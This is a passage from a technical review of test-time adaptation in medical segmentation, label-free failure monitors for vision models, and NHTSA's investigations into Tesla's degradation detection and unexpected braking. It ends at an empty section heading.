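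Some methods still helped the stronger model. VPTTA and PASS each raised its score by more than a point, and Deng and colleagues' method raised it by 1.9 points. Their method learns only from voxels where the model's answer stays the same when parts of one patient's different MRI images are swapped.

TENT doesn't always harm a model that already performs well. *EviATTA* (2026) adapted a general medical segmentation model to one image at a time. TENT lowered the model's score from 0.823 to 0.806 on the African tumours but raised it from 0.848 to 0.860 on the children's tumours.

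Wu and colleagues tested how a model performs when it moves between hospitals repeatedly by running prostate scans from three hospitals through it twice, with 37 patients in each round. TENT's score at the second hospital fell from 0.711 in the first round to 0.675 in the second, while CoTTA's rose from 0.690 to 0.762. Both methods still scored far above the unadapted model's 0.373, but TENT had started to decline after a few dozen patients.

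### Choosing between two corrections

If one kind of correction suits some patients and harms others, the software could try to choose for each patient. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *HD-TTA*, built such a system for brain tumours. It works on the model's output for one patient and never changes the parameters:

1. The software flags an outline if it contains fewer than 300 voxels, or if more than 5% of the marked volume has a tumour probability between 0.3 and 0.7. It leaves other outlines alone.
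2. For a flagged case, it makes two new outlines. One assumes that the model marked too much, so it smooths the edge and pulls stray parts towards the centre. The other assumes that the model marked too little, so it grows the outline until it reaches an edge in the image.
3. It chooses the larger outline only if the added tissue is about as bright as the part of the tumour that the model was confident about. Otherwise it uses the smaller one.

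The brightness test computes

S = exp[−½ (|μ₁ − μ₀| / 1.5σ₀)²]

where μ₁ is the mean brightness of the added tissue, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation in the confident part. The software requires S to exceed 0.95, so the two means can differ by at most about half a standard deviation.

Jhawar and Wang trained a model on adult gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and tested it on 99 children's tumours and 144 meningiomas, which grow from the membranes around the brain. "Mirrored views" means averaging the model's outputs over flipped copies of the scan. HD-TTA also does this before making its own corrections.

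| Tumours and method | Dice | HD95 (mm) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, unadapted | 0.865 | 8.2 | 0.829 |
| Children, mirrored views | 0.870 | 6.6 | 0.834 |
| Children, HD-TTA | 0.873 | 5.4 | 0.863 |
| Meningioma, unadapted | 0.128 | 73.5 | 0.138 |
| Meningioma, mirrored views | 0.132 | 72.2 | 0.146 |
| Meningioma, HD-TTA | 0.106 | 64.6 | 0.196 |

On the children's scans, HD-TTA improved all three measures, but more than half of the gain in Dice and HD95 came from the mirrored views. Choosing between corrections had no measurable benefit, because always using the smaller outline gave the same average scores. Leaving confident cases alone helped. When the researchers applied the corrections to every child, precision rose to 0.902 but Dice fell to 0.854, because the software deleted real tumour.

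The same thing probably happened with the meningiomas. Jhawar and Wang present the higher precision and lower HD95 as a gain in safety, but the fall in Dice suggests that the outlines left out more of the tumour, which is also a safety problem in radiotherapy. With a Dice score near 0.1, the model is useless for meningiomas, and a system that only adjusts its outlines cannot fix that.

### Why the hospital could not tell

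A hospital that ran TENT on images from its Philips and Canon scanners could not have told which scanner's results it improved and which it made worse. TENT makes the model more confident on both, and it would have changed the model's outlines on both. Without a specialist's outline for comparison, nobody could tell which changes were corrections.

Gu and colleagues tested how well software can choose between original and adapted models without labels. Across ten changes of site, TENT and new statistics each made results worse in six cases, and SAR and EATA each did so in seven. Choosing the version with the lowest entropy replaced the original model in nine cases and made results worse in five of them. A stricter rule replaced the original only when several checks agreed, including a language model's visual comparison of the outlines. This happened in two cases, and results improved in both.

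The stricter rule avoided harm mainly because it changed very little. It left three models with Dice scores below 0.1 as they were, although new statistics would have raised one of those scores from 0.089 to 0.385. A hospital has to choose between methods as well as between settings of one method, but most earlier studies of label-free selection tested only the choice of settings, according to *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026).

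A few local labels improved the average result. Retraining about 40% of the network on five labelled images raised the average over the ten changes from 0.483 to 0.737, but did harm in one case. With twenty labelled images, Gu and colleagues' system reached 0.774 and did no harm in any of them. These figures may be too favourable, because slices from one patient could appear in both the labelled set and the test set. Retraining on only one image did harm in seven of the ten cases.

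Checking the outline's shape doesn't solve the problem either. Karani and colleagues guided adaptation with a second network that had learned what correct outlines usually look like and nudged the model's outlines towards plausible ones. This can remove holes and ragged edges, but a plausible outline can still be wrong for the patient. Suppose a diseased heart chamber is 6 cm across and the model draws a smooth, well-centred outline 5 cm across. That outline would be reasonable for a healthier heart, but if the chamber is roughly spherical, the volume calculated from it is 42% too small.

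### What the scores leave out

A small lesion, like a distant pedestrian in a road scene, has little effect on the Dice score. If a patient has one tumour of 10,000 voxels and another of 100, a model that outlines the large one exactly and misses the small one scores 0.995, even though the small one may change the treatment. Benchmarks can also exclude difficult cases before testing. Yu and colleagues discarded pieces of tissue slides in which tumour filled less than 1% of the image, so their results don't show how adapted models handle tiny tumours or healthy tissue.

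Averages also hide patients for whom the model failed. On Canon scans, the unadapted model in Wu and colleagues' study scored an average of 0.645 out of 1 for the right side of the heart, with a standard deviation of 0.374. A spread that wide means some outlines were nearly right and others missed almost everything. TENT raised the average to 0.682 but reduced the standard deviation only to 0.357, so many of the failures probably remained. The studies do not report results by sex or ethnic group, so a gain for most patients could hide a loss for a smaller group.

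None of these experiments examined how the outlines would affect treatment. Radiotherapy teams add a safety margin around the tumour, which may compensate for an outline that is 2 mm too small all round but not for a separate nodule that the model missed. Two outlines with the same Dice score could therefore lead to very different doses. A doctor might also notice and correct a ragged outline but accept a smooth one that is equally wrong.

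## Tests of monitors that work without labels

A monitor is software that runs alongside a model and raises an alarm when the model seems to be failing. Without labels, the monitor can't measure the error rate directly, so it needs a proxy that it can compute from the images and the model's outputs. No proxy is reliable in every situation, because identical images can come with different error rates. Researchers therefore test monitors on labelled data. They hide the labels from the monitor, then use them to check how many failures it detected, how long it took to detect them and how many false alarms it raised.

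### An alarm for adapting models

Schirmer and colleagues designed an alarm that should go off when an adapting model fails by their definition, with an average error rate since deployment that exceeds the source model's by more than the tolerance. The software cannot know either rate exactly, so it compares cautious estimates and raises the alarm when

Lₜ > U + ε

Here Lₜ is a lower bound on the average error rate after t batches, U is an upper bound on the source model's error rate, and ε is the tolerance, usually five percentage points in the experiments.

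A monitor that checks after every batch has many chances to raise a false alarm. If a hospital ran an independent test every day with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 99% chance of at least one within 100 days. To avoid this, the researchers calculate Lₜ as a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. They limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 20%, however long the monitor runs. This makes the alarm slower, because each bound needs a wider margin than a single test would, especially in the first few batches.

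With labels, the software could calculate Lₜ from the model's actual errors. Without them, it counts uncertain predictions, where uncertainty is one minus the model's confidence in its answer. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, run the source model on 1,000 labelled cases and find the uncertainty threshold that best separates wrong answers from right ones.
2. After each update, run the adapted model on the same 1,000 cases and choose a new threshold.
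3. Find the share of new predictions above the threshold, averaged over all batches so far.
4. Subtract the share of the original cases on which the source model was uncertain but right.
5. Subtract a margin for sampling error, which gives Lₜ.

Step 2 is necessary because adaptation can change the scale of the uncertainty. Suppose most of the source model's wrong answers have an uncertainty above 0.3. After thousands of TENT updates, the wrong answers might have an uncertainty of only 0.1 to 0.2. With the old threshold, the software would count them all as confident, and the alarm would not go off.

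This step also takes a lot of computation. With batches of 32, the software has to process 1,000 old images for every 32 new ones, although Schirmer and colleagues suggest it could do this less often. The hospital or car must also store the labelled images, which may be a privacy problem if they are other patients' scans.

### A worked example

Suppose the source model was wrong in 8% of the original cases and uncertain but right in another 4%. In use, the adapted model is uncertain about 30% of new cases. Ignoring sampling error, the calculation is

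error rate ≥ 30% − 4% = 26%

The alarm level is 8% + 5% = 13%, so the alarm goes off.

The margins for sampling error make a large difference. With 1,000 labelled cases, the paper's formula adds √(ln(1/0.025)/1,000), or about 6 points, to the source model's error rate, which raises the alarm level to 19%. If the 4% figure needs the same margin, the minimum error rate falls to 20%, before any allowance for chance in the new images. That is only 1 point above the alarm level, so the alarm might go off only after a long wait. With 10,000 labelled cases, each margin would be about 2 points, so the alarm level would be 15% and the minimum error rate 24%.

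With 100 labelled cases, the same formula gives a margin of 19 points. But Schirmer and colleagues report that using 100 cases instead of 1,000 barely changed either bound, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

The calculation also works only if uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. The next table shows three possible situations, with all figures given as percentages of new cases. The monitor can calculate only the first and last columns.

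| Situation | Uncertain | Uncertain but right | Confident but wrong | True error rate | Calculated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty still works | 30 | 5 | 2 | 27 | 26 |
| Model has become too cautious | 30 | 20 | 1 | 11 | 26 |
| Many confident errors | 10 | 4 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

In the second situation, the alarm goes off even though the error rate is within the tolerance. This could happen if a new scanner produced grainier images that were harder to classify but that the model still classified correctly. In the third, the error rate is too high but the alarm does not go off. This does not violate the paper's formal assumption, which protects only against false alarms.

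### Tests on photographs and satellite images

None of the tests used driving or clinical data. Schirmer and colleagues used ordinary photographs with and without artificial noise. They also had models classify portraits from American school yearbooks by gender and satellite images by land use. They adapted the models with TENT, CoTTA, SAR and a method called SHOT, and repeated the main experiments 20 times.

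| Images | Change since training | True error rate | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | None | Below the alarm level | Silent |
| Photographs | Strongest artificial noise | Above it from the start | Within 25 batches |
| Yearbook portraits | From 1930–1969 to 1970–2013 | Above it | Sounded promptly |
| Satellite images | From 2002–2014 to 2015–2017 | Rising, but below it | Silent |

These results held for all four adaptation methods. In another experiment, the researchers gradually increased the noise and compared their alarm with one that had every label. The alarm with labels went off first, and the label-free one followed soon after. A simpler monitor, which treated the average uncertainty as the error rate, detected the failure in only one of four cases.

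Twenty-five batches of 32 make 800 images, which a radiology department running 100 scans a day through the model would need eight days to collect. A camera records 800 frames in 27 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h covers about 740 metres. The real delay would probably be longer, because the method assumes independent samples and successive video frames are nearly identical. The strong noise was also present from the first batch, and a failure that starts later takes longer to raise the running average.

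The researchers also made a model collapse by running TENT with a very high learning rate on slightly noisy photographs. Within a few steps, the model gave every image the same label. The alarm went off shortly afterwards, even with a tolerance of 20 points. Recalibration probably explains why the alarm worked. A collapsed model also gets nearly all of the 1,000 labelled photographs wrong, so the best threshold counts almost every prediction as uncertain.

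A model's collapse would be harder to detect in cancer screening. A model that calls every scan normal would be wrong about only 0.5% of the women, so an alarm with a tolerance of five percentage points would not go off even if every label were available. The hospital would have to monitor the share of cancers missed instead of the overall error rate.

### When the uncertainty alarm fails

Some methods adapt only a network's last layer, which turns features into class scores. Schirmer and colleagues tested two of these, T3A and STAD, and found that the alarm failed under strong noise. Both methods rescale the last layer at every step. At first, this leaves all predictions with similar uncertainty, so no threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Using the distance between an image's features and the typical features of the nearest class instead of uncertainty gave better estimates.

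The researchers could identify this problem because they had labels. If the alarm stayed silent at a hospital without labels, staff could not tell whether the model was working or the proxy was unsuitable. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that verifying their key assumption requires a labelled stream of new data. In their tests, the assumption held most of the time, with slight violations in the first few batches of some streams.

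The one persistent violation occurred when a source model that did not adapt was tested on photographs with the strongest noise. If the model never changes, the method never recalibrates its threshold, so the assumption is harder to meet. The researchers leave a solution for fixed models to future work. This gap is significant because the models known to be in use in cars and clinics are fixed between releases.

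They also warn that detection may be too slow where a late alarm is much worse than a false one. One option is to control how often false alarms occur instead of limiting them over the whole deployment, which would allow a faster response.

### Disagreement between models

Several models can fit the same training data equally well and still give different answers on unfamiliar images. Nguyen and colleagues use this in a monitor called D3M. They train a network whose last layer is a probability distribution over possible class scores, from which software can draw many alternative sets of predictions. The monitor then works in two stages:

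1. Before deployment, repeatedly draw small sets of images from the original distribution. For each set, record the largest disagreement between the main model and any of the alternatives.
2. In use, calculate the same figure for an equally large set of new images. Raise an alarm if it exceeds 90% of the recorded figures.

For example, if the largest disagreement was below 15% in nine out of ten original sets and is 35% for 20 new images, the alarm goes off. When nothing has changed, each check has about a 10% chance of a false alarm.

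The researchers tested D3M on three datasets in which the model was known to perform worse on the new data. The table gives the percentage of checks that detected the drop in performance.

| New data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from different hospitals | 89 | 93 | 99 |
| Small photographs from a newer collection | 40 | 45 | 74 |
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38 | 25 | 69 |

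The tissue result is the strongest evidence here that a monitor can detect a failure on clinical images quickly. A detector based on distance from the original data found the problem in 16% of checks with 10 images and 89% with 50. An earlier disagreement method, Detectron, did slightly better than D3M with 10 and 20 images, but it needs the original training data and must train more models during use. D3M's results on the heart disease records varied widely between repeat runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for sets of 50.

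The tissue test does not show whether D3M would ignore a harmless change, such as a new stain that the model handles well. The researchers tested this only on the hospital records, where D3M rarely raised a needless alarm but distance-based detectors raised many. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and, according to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the work, added patients over 85 to the test data. D3M detected the resulting drop in performance, but so did all the other methods.

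D3M's guarantees assume that the correct answer for a given input has not changed, so they do not cover a new diagnostic guideline. D3M also relies on its alternative predictions differing where the main model is wrong. They all use the same features, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the predictions' diversity. If a mark from a faulty detector produces the same features as a real lesion, the alternative predictions may all be wrong in the same way.

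D3M is designed for a fixed model. After a test-time update, the recorded disagreements would describe an earlier version of the model, so the software would have to recalculate them. The maker also has to build the special last layer into the model, so a hospital could not simply add D3M to a product it had bought.

### Entropy, dropout and image style

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) developed a test that detects changes in the entropy of a model's predictions. It works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, suppose the entropy was above 0.2 for half of the original images. The software starts with one imaginary coin and, for each new image, bets a fifth of its money that the entropy will be above 0.2. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of it ever reaching 20 coins is at most 5%. If the entropy is above 0.2 for 80% of the new images, the software typically reaches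 20 coins after about 30 images.

Schirmer and colleagues object that a change in entropy does not necessarily mean that the model has become less accurate. TENT adapts a model by lowering the entropy of its predictions, so the test might react to these updates rather than to a rise in errors.

*AETTA* estimates accuracy directly by measuring how often the model's answer changes under dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. If the model is well calibrated, this rate can be used to estimate its error rate. But adaptation often damages calibration, and Schirmer and colleagues note that the method gives no guarantee about false alarms. Nam and colleagues add that dropout can switch off the parts of the network that carry the most useful information, so the model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the image.

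Their own method, SICL, gives each prediction a new confidence score. It assumes that an image's style, such as its contrast, is separate from its content, such as the objects in it. The software makes 20 versions of the image's features with altered style and counts how many receive the same answer as the original. If 18 do, the initial score is 0.9. It then makes versions with distorted content, which should change the answer. If 4 of 20 still receive the original answer, the final score is

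0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72

A fully collapsed model would give the same answer for every version, so its score would be 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. Nam and colleagues nevertheless say that if a model can no longer tell content from style, it needs to be adapted again, because better confidence scores cannot repair it.

On corrupted photographs, SICL reduced calibration error by an average of 13 percentage points compared with other methods. The remaining error averaged between 5.5 and 10.7 points, depending on the dataset and the order of the images. The average score could therefore misstate the model's accuracy by more than the five-point tolerance in Schirmer and colleagues' tests. Separating style from content may also work poorly for some medical images. In a CT scan, for example, brightness shows tissue density, so changing it can change the diagnosis.

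| Method | What it measures | Main assumption | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schirmer and colleagues | Share of uncertain predictions | Uncertainty still separates right answers from wrong ones | An alarm for a higher error rate |
| D3M | Disagreement between alternative predictions | Correct answers have not changed, and the alternatives differ where the model fails | An alarm for worse performance |
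| Bar and colleagues | Changes in entropy | A change in entropy indicates harm | An alarm for changed entropy |
| AETTA | Changes in the answer under dropout | The model is calibrated | An estimate of accuracy |
| SICL | Stability when image style changes | Style and content are separate | A confidence score for each image |

### Predicting failures in simulated driving

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor designed to predict a driving model's failures a few seconds in advance. The monitor uses attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel in the camera image affects the steering. In the paper's example, the driving model responded mainly to the edges of the lane during normal driving, but also to the background shortly before it left the road.

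The software reduces each map to a single number, such as the average change since the previous frame. It records these numbers during normal driving in sunshine and sets a threshold that 5% of them exceed. In use, it raises an alarm if the highest number within one second is above the threshold.

The researchers tested ThirdEye in a simulator with DAVE-2, a small network that only steers. The car drove at a constant 30 miles per hour and left the road 349 times. Bad weather or darkness caused about a third of these failures, and deliberately faulty versions of the model, such as those trained with wrong labels, caused the rest. The figures are percentages for alarms three seconds before the failure, and they compare ThirdEye with SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that examines only the camera images.

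| Cause of failure | ThirdEye: failures detected | ThirdEye: alarms that were right | SelfOracle: failures detected | SelfOracle: alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 100 | 30 | 77 | 20 |
| Milder weather | 94 | 33 | 93 | 23 |
| Faulty model | 100 | 69 | 54 | 40 |
| Average | 98 | 44 | 75 | 27 |

The faulty models drove in sunshine, so their camera images were normal, and SelfOracle missed nearly half of the failures. ThirdEye detected them all because its attention maps depend on the model as well as the image. A monitor for an adapting model needs to detect such failures, since adaptation can damage the model while the camera images stay normal.

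More than half of ThirdEye's alarms were false, even though the car failed about five times per lap. On a real road, where failures are much rarer, a far larger share of the alarms would be false. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers counted false alarms in normal or abnormal conditions. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 40 metres in three seconds, which the researchers considered enough to avoid the failure. They did not test higher speeds or traffic.

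### Detecting unfamiliar road scenes

A newer approach is to detect scenes unlike those in the training data, whether or not the model is about to fail. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses general-purpose vision models trained on large and varied image collections. Its best detector uses one of these, Grounding DINO, to summarise each image as 768 numbers. A second model learns which combinations are common in Cityscapes street scenes, and the detector flags images with rare ones.

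The researchers set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector missed.

| Unfamiliar images | Missed |
|---|---|
| Real rain | 35 |
| Real fog | 8 |
| Real snow | 4 |
| Real night scenes | 2 |
| Real obstacles on the road | 16 |
| Artificial light fog | 36 |
| Artificial dense fog | 0 |
| Artificial lens flare | 5 |

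The model's own uncertainty was a much weaker signal. A detector based on the entropy of a segmentation model's output missed 88% of the images with obstacles and 90% of those with dense fog. The lens flare result is encouraging because bright light is one of the conditions that Tesla's degradation detection is supposed to recognise. But artificial flare may be easier to detect than real glare, and it covers only some of the ways sunlight can spoil an image.

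The results for real weather may be too favourable. All the familiar images came from Cityscapes and the bad-weather images from another collection, so the detector may have partly responded to differences in camera or location. The artificial-fog test avoids this problem because it uses Cityscapes images with fog added. In that test, the detector missed more than a third of the images with light fog.

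The driving model also does not necessarily get an unfamiliar image wrong. Keser and colleagues tested this on images of roads in India, using segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. One model's mIoU was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter that the detector rated most familiar, so discarding three-quarters of the images raised the score by 5.8 points. A car that stopped relying on its camera whenever a scene looked unfamiliar would lose a lot of usable information for a modest gain in accuracy.

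The study tested separate images, so it does not show how early the detector would warn a driver approaching fog or an obstacle. The detector also monitored only the input, so its scores would not change if test-time adaptation damaged the driving model in clear weather.

### A simulated hospital service

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform at two UK NHS trusts. They ran stored chest X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other, through two commercial AI products. Each hospital processed its own images and shared only summary results. New images took 20 seconds on average to appear on the monitoring dashboard. The team includes employees of Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

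FAMOS monitors the images, the products' findings and the readers' agreement with those findings. To check the images, it uses a vision model to summarise each X-ray as a set of numbers and flags unusual combinations. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first site, or 8.7%. The method sets its threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images, so it would flag nearly 10% of almost any collection.

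Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged X-rays had quality issues, although their breakdown of these issues covers only 66 of the 78 flagged X-rays, or 85%. The most common issue was poor patient positioning, followed by implants or medical devices. The flags could help a department improve its images, but the researchers did not check whether the AI products made more mistakes on the flagged X-rays.

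FAMOS monitors the products' findings by keeping a running total for each type of abnormality. Suppose a product normally reports a finding in 10% of patients of a certain age and sex. To test whether the odds of reporting it have doubled, the software adds about 0.60 for each X-ray where the product reports the finding and subtracts about 0.10 for each one where it doesn't. The total tends to fall if the rate is still 10% and to rise if the odds have doubled. An alarm goes off when the total crosses a limit, which the researchers set so that each total had about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

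The charts produced four alarms, three for one product and one for the other. Neither maker updated its product during the study, so the alarms may reflect differences between patients or chance. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts. If each product had 20 types of finding, with one chart for an increase and another for a decrease, chance alone would produce about four alarms across the 80 charts.

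In the third part of the test, four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI's findings on 180 X-rays over ten sessions. At one site, agreement with the AI showed no clear change from its starting level of about 72%. At the other, it rose from about 70% to 83%, as estimated by the statistical model. The readers may have learned when to trust the product, or they may have become less critical. The study had no confirmed diagnoses to distinguish between these explanations. Agreement is therefore a risky proxy for the AI's performance, because it can rise even if the AI is getting worse.

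The study did not introduce a known failure or compare the alarms with correct diagnoses, so it provides no detection rate or measured false alarm rate. The platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's data too late to analyse the images or findings there. If a hospital with the same retention period discovered a missed cancer a year later, it would no longer have the monitoring data from the time of the mistake.

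### False alarms in daily use

The false alarm rates of these monitors are hard to compare because they apply to different units. The table converts them into approximate numbers of false alarms for a model that is working normally. The FAMOS row uses the same assumption of 80 charts as above.

| Monitor | Intended false alarm rate | Result in use |
|---|---|---|
| Schirmer and colleagues | At most 20% over the whole deployment | At most one in five deployments has a false alarm |
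| D3M | 10% per check | 25 a year with 250 daily checks |
| FAMOS, AI findings | 5% per chart over the study | About 4 across 80 charts |
| ThirdEye | 5% of one-second windows | 180 an hour |
| Keser and colleagues | 5% of images | 90 a minute at 30 frames per second |

No driver would tolerate 180 false alarms an hour. A carmaker could raise the threshold, but the monitor would then miss more failures. The carmaker could instead have the monitor wait until several successive windows exceed the threshold, but that would use up part of the three-second warning.

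A hospital has more time. If it checked a model with D3M every working day and the model failed once a year, staff would have to investigate about 25 false alarms for each real one. If specialists had to label 150 X-rays for each of these 26 investigations, they would label 3,900 a year. If false alarms occurred independently, waiting for alarms on two successive days would reduce the false ones to about 2.5 a year, but would delay the response to a real failure by a day. But a harmless change, such as a new scanner, could set off the alarm every day until somebody recalibrated the monitor, which requires enough labels to show that the model still works on the new images.

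## What crash investigations show about driving systems in use

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating failures of Tesla's degradation detection, a monitor already used in traffic. Full Self-Driving (FSD) runs a fixed model that Tesla replaces through updates, so the investigation is evidence about how well a system in use can recognise that it is failing, not about test-time adaptation.

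### What degradation detection is for

A driver heading into low sun can see the glare but can't tell how much of the camera image it has wiped out, so the system must detect the problem and warn the driver in time to take over. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a warning one second before a collision leaves no time to brake. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres a second and, with that reaction time and hard braking, needs about 90 metres to stop. A warning about a stationary car ahead must therefore come more than three seconds before the collision would occur.

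According to NHTSA, Tesla introduced the function by software update in mid-2021, when it began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. Radar does not depend on visible light, so software in a car with both can check one sensor against the other. With cameras alone, the software has to judge image quality from the images themselves.

The investigation covers only poor visibility that the car cannot correct, such as glare, fog and airborne dust. It excludes ordinary rain and darkness because the car has wipers and headlights for them.

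### From four crashes to nine

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after identifying four crashes in glare, fog or dust with Tesla's FSD in use. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. An engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months and is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

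The alleged defect also changed. In 2024 it was that FSD's controls failed to react appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026 it was that degradation detection failed to recognise the problem and warn the driver. This narrower allegation would apply even if no camera could have worked in the glare, because the car could still have warned the driver.

In the crashes that NHTSA has reviewed, the warning function missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. These crashes show that the function can fail in ordinary conditions, but not how often it does. If cars met dangerous glare 1,000 times and the function warned the driver in time on 990 of those occasions, those drivers would have taken over and avoided a crash. Crash records would then include only cases from the other ten, making the function appear to fail every time.

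### Tesla's update and the missing crashes

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it.

Tesla's analysis found that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been on the cars at the time. That doesn't mean it would have prevented them, since an alert half a second earlier would also count as an effect. The test may also favour the update. NHTSA describes some of Tesla's updates as responses to known crashes in the investigation, and a fix designed around a crash will probably do better on that crash than on a new one. Even so, the update would apparently not have changed the other six crashes.

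The agency believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes. A shortage of identified crashes also makes an update harder to test, because engineers need to test it on examples of the failure that they did not use to design the fix.

### The questions of July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, including several for measurements researchers would use to judge a monitor. For two updates, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, the agency asked for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, the thresholds, and the number of training examples that showed fog, glare or dust.

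It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, then to issue an alert, and then to hand over control. These times would show whether a late warning came from slow recognition or from a delay in telling the driver. For each crash, Tesla must list alerts about poor visibility by type, including any that the driver could not see or hear. If a car logged only alerts that the driver could not see or hear, the monitor had recognised the problem and the failure was in how the car responded.

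In one request, the agency asks Tesla why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla tested how this affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. A driver watching the road can hear a chime without looking at the screen, so removing it can make a failure harder to notice even if the detection software is as accurate as before. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore alarms that sound too often. It is not public whether any of the nine cars had the changed alert.

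The agency also requests the emails, tests and safety assessments behind a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It considers the document particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the title alone is weak evidence for anything more.

### Tesla's position and events since July

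Tesla maintains that drivers must supervise FSD at all times, and states in a footnote on its website that the system does not make the car autonomous. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this means using the sensor's raw readings, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but not detail lost because the sensor had already reached its maximum reading. The agency has asked for a technical description, the test results and a list of the cars that have the capability.

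The agency also asks Tesla to defend 15 public statements and videos. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and in another its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Such statements matter because degradation detection works only if the driver is ready to act on it. Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, had already raised this issue in a 2025 message to Tesla. She was concerned that a new function could promote the use of FSD by drowsy drivers and encourage them to rely on it too much.

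Much of Tesla's case is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for one entire response, so there is no public version. Tesla may have a better explanation for the crashes than the published summaries suggest, but outsiders can't assess it.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on the individual crashes, "Radar Saves Us", alert design and the photon-counting tests. As far as public records show, the agency had neither closed the case nor obtained a recall by early December.

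### Braking for no reason

Another investigation examined the opposite error, Tesla cars slowing down for obstacles that were not there. It covered 695,000 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years and all versions of FSD, Autopilot and Tesla's adaptive cruise control. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that in a typical complaint the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the agency identified no collisions.

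Tesla owners had sent NHTSA 99 complaints about unexpected braking by the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022, when the agency opened its investigation, though its opening notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), gives 354. Tesla released two software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that the agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 and announced this on 2 July, citing the low hazard to drivers and the drop in incidents. The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that the cars had no safety defect.

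The updates may well have reduced the braking, but the complaints alone do not prove it. The agency received 1,182 owner complaints in total. If its yearly figures count the same kind of complaint, about 800 arrived between the opening of the investigation and the end of 2023, mostly after Tesla had released the updates. Some may describe earlier events, and the agency notes that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. Complaints can also fall because news coverage stops or drivers get used to the fault. A count of braking events per million miles, before and after each update, would distinguish a real reduction in braking from a change in reporting.

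Tesla's own records contained 25,731 reports, about 22 for every complaint the regulator received. A regulator that relies on owners' complaints will learn of only a small share of cases, even when the fault is obvious to drivers.

### An update that introduced a fault

The recall that coincided with the braking complaints is a well-documented example of an update making a system worse. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) sets out the sequence:

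- **Saturday 23 October 2021, late.** Tesla sent release 2021.36.5.2 to cars in its early-access programme for FSD.
- **Sunday morning.** Customers began to report false collision warnings and emergency braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it switched off the two functions, went back to an earlier version, or did both.
- **Sunday evening.** Engineers reproduced the fault, found its cause and wrote a correction, which they tested overnight.
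- **Monday 25 October.** Tesla began sending out the corrected release and switched the functions back on.

The recall covered 11,704 cars. When Tesla filed its report on 29 October, all but 17 had the correction or a later release. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

The cause was a loss of communication between two chips when one of them woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less consistently, which could produce false readings of other vehicles' speed and trigger the brakes. A network can give worse results after an update even if its parameters are the same, because its output also depends on the software that feeds it images and schedules its work. Testing the network on stored images would probably not have revealed this fault, which appeared only after a specific sequence of events in the car.

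Tesla could respond quickly because the affected cars shared a release number and an earlier version was available. However, the response left some cars with emergency braking switched off, which reduced their protection until they received the correction.

### Which faults drivers notice

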